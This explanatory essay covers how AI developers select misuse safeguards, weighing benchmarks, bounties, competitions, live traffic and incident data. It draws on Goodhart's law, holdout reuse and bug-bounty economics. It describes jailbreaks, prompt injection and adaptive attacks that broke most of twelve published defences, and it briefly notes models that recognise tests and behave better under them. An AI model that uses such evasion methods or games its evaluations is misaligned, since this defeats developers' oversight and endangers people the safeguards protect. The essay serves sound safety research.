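# Choosing AI safeguards by bounties, incidents and deployment data instead of benchmark scores

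## What a safeguard is and how one comes to be chosen

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers sell access to AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The strongest of these models could also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, so developers add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a deployed AI model from giving dangerous help. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses the term a little more narrowly, for technical interventions that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model, and excludes protection against theft of the model.

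Developers cannot build every safeguard their staff think of, because each one takes computing power and engineers' time, and most turn away some people with honest questions. Developers therefore need evidence to choose among them. The easiest evidence to get is a score on a fixed test. They can also look at what happens when people with a motive attack a safeguard, or when millions of ordinary users encounter it. These kinds of evidence sometimes conflict.

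### The main kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to follow written rules that forbid help with dangerous projects, so that it politely refuses requests for such help. On its own, this training does not hold up well against people determined to get around it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), starts from the premise that current training methods are not robust enough.

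A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a hypothetical developer, in which an input classifier reads each request first and an output classifier then reads the request and the answer together. The second classifier can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. Developers train classifiers on examples sorted by written rules. The rules behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Developers can also let a conversation continue after a classifier flags it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions mid-conversation that steer the model's answer away from harm.

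Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive, and can double the bill if that model is as capable as the first. Probes avoid most of this cost. When a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a very small classifier that takes those numbers as its input, and since the main model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations x by a list of learned weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

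score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes. Averaging can fail when many harmless tokens dilute the signal from a few incriminating ones. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. When they placed attack requests inside prompts padded with huge amounts of computer code, the averaging probe missed 99% of them. Their preferred design, which takes the highest average from any sliding window of ten tokens, missed 3%. They also tried using the probe alone for clear cases and sending only the doubtful ones, fewer than one in ten, to a full language model. This combination did slightly better than the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

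Account monitoring follows users over time because some projects look suspicious only when many interactions are viewed together. Anthropic summarises single interactions, then analyses each account's summaries. It warns offenders or, in severe cases, bans their accounts. Bans depend on identity checks to keep users from returning under another name. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic banned several accounts tied to risky virus research and the operator came back under new identities.

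Developers use these measures together, hoping that an attacker who gets past one will be stopped by the next. This is usually called defence in depth, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against the same disease. Layering complicates the choice of safeguards, because a mediocre filter may be worth keeping if it catches what the others miss, while an excellent one may be redundant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes testing safeguards individually to find where each one is weak, and in combination, which can expose failures that don't appear in individual tests.

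### Jailbreaks, red teams and fixed tests

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and forbids it to reveal the murderer. The chatbot declines when a reader asks outright, but names the murderer when the reader types the same question in oDd CaPiTaLs. If the capitals work for most of the novels in the catalogue, the reader has found a universal jailbreak, which is a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. If the chatbot refuses to say who *wrote* the novel, that is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks.

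To find out how good its protection is, the publisher can collect 500 such tricks in a file and run the same file against every new version of the chatbot. This is a static test, and the share of tricks that get the murderer's name is the attack success rate. The publisher can also pay readers to get the name out by whatever means they like. This is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A paid reader who sees the capitals fail and asks for the murderer's diary instead is an adaptive attacker, meaning a person or program that, unlike a static test, changes its attack in response to the safeguard it faces.

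Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ. Clymer and colleagues set a very high bar, requiring a method that turns a question into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, requires a method that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that only accepted participants see. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and from minor ones, which unlock only things the company was blocking out of caution. A report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

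An attack success rate also means little without the number of attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection (attacks that smuggle instructions into text the model reads) succeeds about 50% of the time when the attacker gets ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a developer could accurately report the same result as a success rate of just under 7% per attempt (0.933 to the tenth power is about one half).

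### The cycle of choice

Choosing a safeguard usually takes several decisions. A team proposes variants, such as the same classifier trained on different examples, then tests them, keeps one or two, deploys them, watches what happens and revises. In the AI Security Institute's formal version, the developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they suffice and plans regular reassessments. It then judges whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Reassessment is necessary because new jailbreaks appear after launch. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper reassesses its safeguards intensively. Its red team keeps working after launch, it buys jailbreaks on black markets when an amateur could afford them, and it retrains its models on newly found attacks every 24 hours.

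Anthropic went through this cycle publicly with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. At launch, a broad classifier diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, produced new training data from those rules, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related diversions in testing. It also reports that staff checked that the classifier still generally flagged dangerous material, but it gives no comparable figure for missed attacks.

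What a team learns on each turn depends on where it looks. The evidence by which a developer keeps one safeguard and drops another is its selection signal, and six such signals are in use or on offer:

- benchmark scores, which come from static tests
- bounties, in which a developer pays for each valid report of a weakness
- competitions, in which many attackers go for prizes against the same targets
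- live traffic, meaning the requests of real users, including shadow deployment, where a new safeguard runs on that traffic and the developer records its verdicts without acting on them
- detected misuse, when investigators catch somebody using a model for harm
- incident reports, which document cases where an AI system has caused harm

Benchmarks are convenient because anyone can rerun them and compare the results, but they become less useful over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how they become saturated, with so many models near the top score that the test no longer separates them, and how models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The great advantage of red teams is that they can adapt to the system they are testing. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or limited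 access.

### Goodhart's law

The problem with choosing by a score is known in economics as Goodhart's law: a measure stops tracking what people care about once they start using it to make decisions. Charles Goodhart, a former chief economist of the Bank of England, put it more technically. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a later slogan, that a measure used as a target is no longer a good measure. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that Goodhart was making a technical point and did not oppose targets in general.

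The original wording fits safeguards rather well. The regularity here would be that filters which block more stored attacks are also harder to break. That may hold among filters whose builders never saw the stored attacks, but once a developer picks and tunes filters by how many of those attacks they block, there is less and less reason to expect it.

An invented example shows why a benchmark score might mislead. A developer tests two filters on 1,000 stored attacks, and filter A blocks 990 while filter B blocks 930. The developer then pays a skilled attacker to break each filter, which takes an hour for A and a month for B. A's builders may have trained it on attacks much like the stored ones, so that it catches little beyond their familiar wording, while B misses more of the familiar attacks but detects dangerous subject matter however the attacker phrases it. Someone planning real harm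 needs only one attack that works, and blocking the 990 stored attacks doesn't stop a person who has found a new one.

The month is not conclusive evidence about B, either, because it comes from one attacker on one occasion. Another attacker might find B's weak spot on the first afternoon. Clymer and colleagues propose having several red-teamers attack the same safeguards and plotting, for each red-teamer, the number of harmful requests answered against the hours spent.

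Real filters can similarly swap rank. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with a classifier made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash. On cyberattack requests disguised with known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Gemini missed 8.7%. When the team had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite each request as part of a narrative, the probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%. The team had kept the known jailbreaks out of training and threshold-setting, so this is a failure to generalise and not yet Goodhart's law. But a developer who went on to select filters by their scores on the known jailbreaks would be relying on a poor predictor from the start.

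### Missed attacks against blocked requests

A safeguard can reach an attack success rate of zero by blocking every request. Probes and many classifiers give each request a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. One of the experimental probes in the Google DeepMind paper missed only 0.8% of the known jailbreaks and 4% of the rewritten attacks, the best figures of any design the team compared. But it also flagged 44% of very long, ordinary coding prompts, which is too many for anyone to deploy it.

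Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make a filter block many more harmless requests than attacks. If 100 of a day's million requests are attacks, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will stop about 10,000 of them and at most 100 attacks. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this in their rule for selecting a probe. They set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Different weights might have led them to select a different probe.

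No test result can supply those weights, because the weights depend on how bad a missed attack would be. Anthropic, worried about help with biological weapons, made the opposite choice and at first blocked nearly the whole subject. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these a "safety margin". For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, it made that margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would annoy users.

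A partial remedy is to compare safeguards at the same false-positive rate, so that none can look better merely by blocking more. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes this comparison on 15 models and finds that probes, which are monitors trained on activations, did no better than the models' own refusals. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum security standard, holds that attackers often find activation monitors harder to get round than text filters. The two claims are compatible, since one compares the monitors with refusals and the other with text filters. Matching the rates is fairer than comparing raw scores, but somebody still has to choose the rate, and the ranking may differ at another.

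Counting false positives also depends on where developers draw the line between harmless and harmful, and they move that line. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, in part because the company now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. So some of the improvement came from a change in policy rather than a more accurate classifier.

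In computer security, whether a request is legitimate often depends on who is making it. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own network, takes much the same steps as a criminal. Anthropic explains in its description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that the difference is who does the work and under what authority. A classifier that is given only the text of the request cannot check either. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block such requests from everyone until it has better controls for limiting access to users it knows to be legitimate.

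## Theory: why selection spoils some measures faster than others

Goodhart's law applies to bounties and incident counts as much as to benchmark scores, since all of them are measures, so a developer can't use the law alone to choose between them. It would help to know how fast each measure becomes unreliable once people select by it. That depends on how the measure diverges from the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens. They write G for the goal and M for the measure. For a safeguard, G is how hard it is to break in real use, which nobody can observe directly, and M is something the developer can observe, such as a test score.

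### Four ways for a measure to go bad

The regressional form comes from luck. Any test score is partly merit and partly luck, so a developer who picks the top scorer is picking for both. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a classifier and tests each one once, and suppose that

M = G + noise

where G and the noise are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, which is a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, so the best score averages 1.87 × 1.41, or about 2.64. Merit and luck contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is merit. The winner's true robustness therefore averages only about 1.32, and the other half of its apparent lead is noise.

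The winner is still a sensible choice because it is well above average, though a perfect test would have found a version at 1.87. Its score of 2.64 overstates its robustness because part of that score is luck. If the team retests the winner on new attacks of the same kind, the score will drop to about 1.32 on average, and the team may wrongly think the filter has got worse. Averaging four independent tests of each version cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter and raises the winner's true robustness to about 1.67.

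Opinions differ on how much this effect matters. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on how an agent can reason about a world it is part of, calls it the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising an estimate from evidence) gives the right discount. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, suggests that it may be simple error and not what Goodhart's law is about. In the example, Bayes' rule halves every score, which corrects the team's expectations but leaves the 20 versions in the same order, so the team ships the same one. The discount can change the order when some tests are noisier than others. For example, a filter's score should be discounted more if one person attacked it for an afternoon than if fifty people attacked it for a month.

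The example also assumes that luck almost never changes a score by a huge amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often the two differ by a huge amount. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. Suppose that one version in a hundred was accidentally trained on the test attacks, which adds 10 points to its score. A batch of 20 has an 18% chance of containing such a version, and a batch of 500 almost certainly contains at least one. If any are present, one of them wins regardless of its true robustness. The winner's true robustness then averages about 1.1 for the batch of 20 and about 0.8 for the batch of 500, so testing 25 times as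 many versions gives the team a worse filter on average.

In the extremal form, selection pushes candidates out of the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings stop tracking storm damage when the damage is greatest. Filters may behave similarly. Among those that block between 60% and 95% of some stored attacks, a higher score may well go with a filter that is harder to break. But a team that insists on 99.9% may end up with a filter that blocks every request containing the word "virus", which works on stored attacks that all use the word but fails on new attacks that don't. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp. A team can estimate noise by repeating a test, but it could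 not have predicted the word filter from any amount of data in the 60–95% range.

In the causal form, two things are correlated, and the developer changes one without changing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from reward models, which developers train to predict how highly people will rate an answer. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Real-world measures are equally vulnerable. A developer might count users' complaints to find out how often a classifier blocks harmless requests. Complaints fall when the classifier improves, but they also fall when someone makes the complaint form harder to find. Similarly, detected misuse falls when safeguards improve, but also when the company lays off investigators.

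Other people cause the adversarial form. If people learn that developers choose filters using a public collection of jailbreaks, anyone planning real harm will look outside that collection. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from the cobra effect, in which the problem comes from people responding to the developer's own incentives. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. A bounty hunter could similarly split one jailbreak into five reports.

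The model can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not consider this because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a measure, and it warned that its results might not hold once models could. Models now increasingly recognise tests, and one that refuses more reliably when it suspects a test will make its refusal training look better than it is.

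These mechanisms work at different speeds. Random noise doesn't grow as a test ages, and extremal failure appears only once selection has gone far enough. But attackers learn from each encounter, so a test that can't be updated in response becomes a worse measure each time.

### How a test set wears out

Developers usually check a filter on a holdout, a set of examples kept out of its training. The first score is an unbiased estimate of how the filter performs on similar examples. Later scores become less reliable if developers adjust the filter in response to the result and check it again on the same examples, because each score carries a little information about what is in the set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that repeated use of a holdout can easily produce a model that fits the holdout but not new data.

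A team can overfit a holdout even if it learns only each filter's total score. As an extreme example, suppose the holdout contains 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, and a team submits 400 filters that assign their verdicts by coin toss. Most score within a few points of 50%. The team reverses all the verdicts of any filter that scores below 50%, so that every filter is now slightly better than chance on these 1,000 requests. It then combines the filters by majority vote. The combined filter will score about 69% on the holdout and 50% on new requests. No sensible team would work this way, but keeping every tweak that raises the score and dropping the rest has a similar effect more slowly.

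All the remedies limit the feedback a team gets from the holdout. Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program between the two that compares a filter's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the scores roughly agree, the program returns the training score, which the team already knew. If they differ widely, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. This keeps the team from working out how the filter did on any particular stored attack. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any member's data. The protection runs out after too many bad ideas have been tested. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number it can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout quadruples that number. The scheme in that paper is stricter and answers only yes or no.

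Before *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), contest organisers protected public leaderboards with rough measures such as rounding scores or limiting how often people could submit. The paper proposes showing a team a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the old score stays up. Submitting the 400 coin-tossing filters would reveal almost nothing under this rule, since hardly any of them beats the best so far by enough. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed scores stay accurate, and they also tested the rule on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions.

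A later revision of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) attributes the guarantee to how little information passes between organiser and team. Ten bits of feedback can lead a team to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different filters, and a big enough test set is unlikely to overrate any of them by much. The protection is weaker when people hold several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed to keep the error below ε with k accounts grows roughly as k/ε³. Twenty teams inside one company, each with its own access to the test, would therefore need about twenty times as many stored attacks as one team. Halving the permitted error would require about eight times as many.

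Rationing keeps a score close to the filter's real performance on attacks like the stored ones, but next year's attacks may be different. The experiments in the next section deal with that gap. To learn about next year's attacks, a developer has to get somebody to invent them, which usually costs money.

### What the price of a flaw measures

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Software buyers couldn't tell which of two products was safer, so manufacturers had little reason to invest in safety. Schechter wanted to give buyers a number they could compare. Cryptographers already thought about security this way. A system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief motivated by money, unless the thief can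 spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak can be reused in this way, so it is worth far more to an attacker than any single answer.

A company can find a lower limit on the cost of obtaining a new flaw in its own product by paying a fixed reward for each one and repairing it, until the reports stop. In theory, anyone able to find another flaw for less than the reward would have claimed it. The company can find an upper limit for a competitor's product by buying a single flaw in it, since a criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price. If the company's lower limit exceeds the competitor's upper limit, its own product is safer, at least until the competitor repairs the flaw.

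Nobody knows the right reward in advance, so Schechter suggested raising it over time until somebody reports a flaw. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, gives an example. A company offers $100, and the offer grows by a dollar an hour until somebody claims it, then drops back to $100. (The paper says "a day", but its totals are only correct with hourly increases.) After two months of reports and repairs, fourteen days have passed without a new report, the reward has reached $436, and the company releases the product and restarts the reward at $250. After four more reports, 32 days pass without another, and the company tells the trade press that the reward is now $1,018. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but risks losing all of it to a rival who reports the flaw first. Ozment recognises this as a Dutch auction in reverse, with one buyer, many sellers and a price that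 climbs until somebody accepts it.

An AI developer could compare two classifiers the same way, by raising the reward for breaking each one and keeping the one that took the larger reward to break. The result would be in dollars, which people outside the field understand.

The weak point is inferring that a product is secure because nobody has claimed the reward. An unclaimed reward of $1,018 may mean that flaws are expensive to find, or that nobody has been looking. Testers have to learn the product at their own expense first, and Ozment concedes that the company doesn't know how many of them are at work. Ozment suggests encouraging testers to register with a trusted third party, but keeping the exact number from the public so that testers can't easily agree to hold out for a higher reward. Outsiders then can't tell whether five people failed to find a flaw or five hundred did. Even if they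 knew the number, drawing conclusions from very few finds would take some statistical care, as the record of Anthropic's bounties will show.

The argument also assumes that the reward is the best offer a tester will get. Ozment accepts that the company won't hear of a flaw that sells for more on the black market, or one that its finder would rather use. A terrorist who wants a weapon won't be swayed by the reward, although the amount of skilled work needed to break the safeguard still matters to them. A tester who reports a flaw can also sell it to criminals before the company repairs it. Ozment would withhold part of the reward if attackers turn out to be using the flaw before the repair.

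Both sides can cheat. An engineer might plant flaws for a friend outside the company to find, an example of the cobra effect. A company whose reward has grown too large for its liking might reset it by having a front man report a flaw the company already knew about. A third party who checks the reports and holds the prize money makes some of this harder.

A less obvious problem is that a bounty can hurt a company's reputation. Customers often judge software by the number of repairs its maker issues, so a company that pays people to find flaws can seem worse than one that doesn't search for them. In Ozment's story, a competitor without a bounty boasts that nobody has found a single flaw in its product, and sales of the tested product plummet. The bounty may also cost more than the company expects, because reports can surge after release, when customers use the product in conditions that no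 tester imagined, and the company now pays for reports that volunteers used to send in free.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla raised the more basic question of whether repairing flaws prevents much harm, and Ozment takes it seriously. If flaws are numerous and scattered at random, a tester is unlikely to find the one a criminal would have found next. Ozment thinks that some flaws are easier to find than others, so testers and criminals tend to find the same ones. If Rescorla is right, a bounty on a released product would help buyers compare products but wouldn't make the products much safer. His doubt seems stronger for AI safeguards than for ordinary software, because there are so many ways to phrase a request. But retraining a classifier on one jailbreak may also block similar ones.

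Bounties are only one kind of market in flaws. Rainer Böhme, in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006), warned that people were using the term "vulnerability market" for different things. Brokers buy flaws and, as *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* describes, share them with their clients. Traders could also exchange contracts that pay out if somebody breaks a system by a given date, and the price would serve as a running estimate of the probability. Insurance premiums could reflect a similar estimate. These prices would be informative even while nobody was reporting flaws. Still, *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* compares bounties with security testing during development and with government purchases of flaws, and rates bounties highest on a qualitative scale.

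### Wind tunnels and test flights

Bounty hunters stand in for criminals, but the jailbreaks they report for a reward hurt nobody. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, whose name is also on Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's, had a general theory of such stand-ins. In a posthumous paper in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), he argued that all real gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention. Somebody or something produces variants without knowing which will work, the environment eliminates most of them, and the rest survive. "Blind" here means without foresight, though the search can still follow a plan. McCarty (2003), in *the blind man's knowing*, repeats an image from Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, of a blind man feeling his way down an unfamiliar street with a cane.

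A blind man can use a cane to find the kerb before his foot does. Campbell called such shortcuts vicarious, because they select in place of the environment. People can also screen new ideas against what they have already learned before the environment tests them, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web, a website on systems theory.

Engineers build these shortcuts deliberately. Vincenti contrasted the early French aircraft builders, who could select designs only by flying them, with the Wright brothers, who eliminated bad designs by calculation and experiment before flying. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* describes how Vincenti studied 19 related wings between 1946 and 1948 while running one of the first two American supersonic wind tunnels large enough for aerodynamic testing. A wind-tunnel test is a substitute trial that is cheaper and faster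 than a trial in use, in this case a flight, and doesn't endanger a pilot.

According to Campbell, a shortcut's authority comes only from earlier trials in use. People can generally trust their eyes because evolution weeded out eyes that were dangerously misleading. Engineers can trust a wind tunnel once they have compared its readings with flights. Campbell also warned that instruments themselves affect results. A pattern on a radar screen is poor evidence of an aeroplane if the radar itself could have produced it. Similarly, a high score on a stored test is poor evidence of a good filter if familiarity with the test could have produced it.

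The six selection signals range roughly from substitute trials to trials in use. The table starts with the substitute trials and has a separate row for shadow deployment.

| Signal | Taken from real use | Still a stand-in, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The safeguard | The attacker, the attacks and the harm |
| Competitions | Attackers who adapt | Their motive, the setting and the harm |
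| Bounties | Attackers who adapt, often to the deployed safeguard | Their motive and the harm |
| Shadow deployment | Users' requests | Users' reactions to the new safeguard |
| Other live traffic | Users' requests and their reactions | Harm, which mostly happens out of sight |
| Detected misuse | People trying to do harm | Misuse that investigators miss |
| Incident reports | The harm | Harm that nobody reports or traces to AI |

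The relative order of bounties and shadow deployments, in the middle of the ranking, is debatable. Bounty hunters adapt to the safeguard as real attackers do, though their motives differ. A shadow deployment has real users, but they can't react to a safeguard that never blocks them.

### Five questions for comparing the signals

The mechanisms above suggest five questions to ask about any selection signal.

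1. Does the test adapt to the safeguard? Stored attacks stay inside the range that somebody has already explored, so they give little warning of extremal failure. An adaptive attacker goes looking for the edge of that range.
2. Does somebody pay the tester to find failure? Schechter's argument depends on people who profit from a break. Employees whose bonuses depend on a launch date have the opposite incentive.
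3. Is the material fresh? A developer can tune a filter, knowingly or not, to attacks that have already been through the test several times. Nobody can tune it to the details of an attack that nobody has invented yet.
4. How close is the measured event to real harm? A harmful answer is several steps away from an injury, and measure and goal can come apart at each step.
5. How fast and how complete is the feedback? A team that revises its classifier every week can't steer by a figure that arrives once a year. Missing cases are as bad as late ones. Ozment makes both complaints about counting repaired flaws, since the count depends partly on how many people use the product and nobody has it until the product has been out for some time. Incident counts have the same two faults.

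No signal is likely to do well on all five. Signals closer to harm are usually slower and less complete, since serious harm is rare and the people who cause it try to hide it. Engineers could check their wind tunnels against real flights, but for the worst risks, such as biological weapons, nobody wants to check a safeguard against a real attack. Developers can only check one substitute against another that is closer to real use, for instance by testing whether the filters that do best on stored attacks also take a paid attacker the most work to get past.

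## Controlled tests: stored attacks, adaptive attackers and the cost of a break

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether defences that do well against stored attacks also stop attackers who adapt to them. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got through most of them more than 90% of the time.

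### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In these experiments, only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested on stopping users from getting harmful answers. The other ten were tested on stopping prompt injection, so most of the evidence comes from a related problem. The defences are of familiar kinds, though. Three add instructions to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any text from outside to keep the model on that request. Another three train the model on examples of known attacks, and four are separate filters, including Google's commercial product Model Armor. The remaining two depend on a secret. One of them, Data Sentinel, prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspicious text that follows, and raises an alarm if the key doesn't come back.

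In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed text, observed the system's response, and kept and revised the most promising attempts. In the automated search, one language model wrote the proposals and another graded them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. For some defences, the team instead trained an attacking model, rewarding it for attempts that came closer to working. Goodhart's law also applied to the attackers. Against a defence called StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

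MetaSecAlign, one of the defences trained on known attacks, let through only 2% of the stored attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office-like tasks for AI agents, but the search beat it 96% of the time. The search beat Circuit Breakers 100% of the time and RPO 98% of the time. It beat MELON, the other defence with a secret, 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time once the attacker had MELON's published description. The most resistant of the 12 defences was PIGuard, a filter, which the search beat 71% of the time.

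The team ran both a stored attack and the adaptive search against seven of the defences on AgentDojo. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the last column, for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) | Stored attack succeeds (Gemini) | Adaptive search succeeds (Gemini) | Adaptive search succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
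| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On Gemini, the stored attack ranks the defences in roughly the same order as the adaptive search, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 (1 would mean identical orderings). But it is a very poor guide to how much protection each defence offers. MELON blocked every stored attack but failed 89% of the time against the adaptive search. On GPT-5 Mini, the stored attack never worked, with or without a defence, so a developer relying on it could not have ranked the eight set-ups, which the adaptive search broke between 47% and 81% of the time.

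Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero scores on public tests are often among the easiest to break. Their results for Gemini don't support this, because the two defences that scored zero, PIGuard and MELON, also held up best against the search, though MELON did so only narrowly. PIGuard's lead may be partly due to over-blocking, since Gemini completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no defence. The researchers say it is unclear whether the filters would keep their small advantage at an acceptable false-positive rate.

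The team also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them and at least one person succeeded in every one, but this compares a single run of a program with the combined attempts of many people. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

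The contest also shows why raw success rates are a poor way to compare defences. On one task, 9.3% of submissions beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 23.8% beat the same model with the PromptGuard filter in front of it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants didn't know which systems had a defence, and the rate depends on who attempts a challenge, how skilled they are and how often they submit.

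Nasr and colleagues say that they did not aim to rank the 12 defences. They followed each inventor's own test procedure, so many of the figures are not comparable. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and asked only whether a defence breaks. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours isn't truly secure, even though it might stop most amateurs. A developer choosing between safeguards needs to know how hard each one is to break, which is closer to Schechter's question. The number of attempts before the first success gives some indication. On Gemini the median was 13 without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded.

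### What else a safety score can measure

A score on a fixed test can mislead even if nobody has tuned anything to the test, because it may measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety scores partly reflect a model's general capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each of a range of safety benchmarks.

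Several safety benchmarks correlated very strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The average correlation between the capability tests themselves was 0.68. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing. By contrast, scores on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse.

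Later work suggests that the problem is much smaller for jailbreaks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the 2024 data and lists three jailbreak tests among the benchmarks that are not prone to safetywashing. In their own comparison of 21 models, Wang, Han and colleagues (*Safety, or Just Capability?*, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between knowledge scores and jailbreak resistance. The correlation was 0.34 across a larger group of 41 models, with a wide margin of error.

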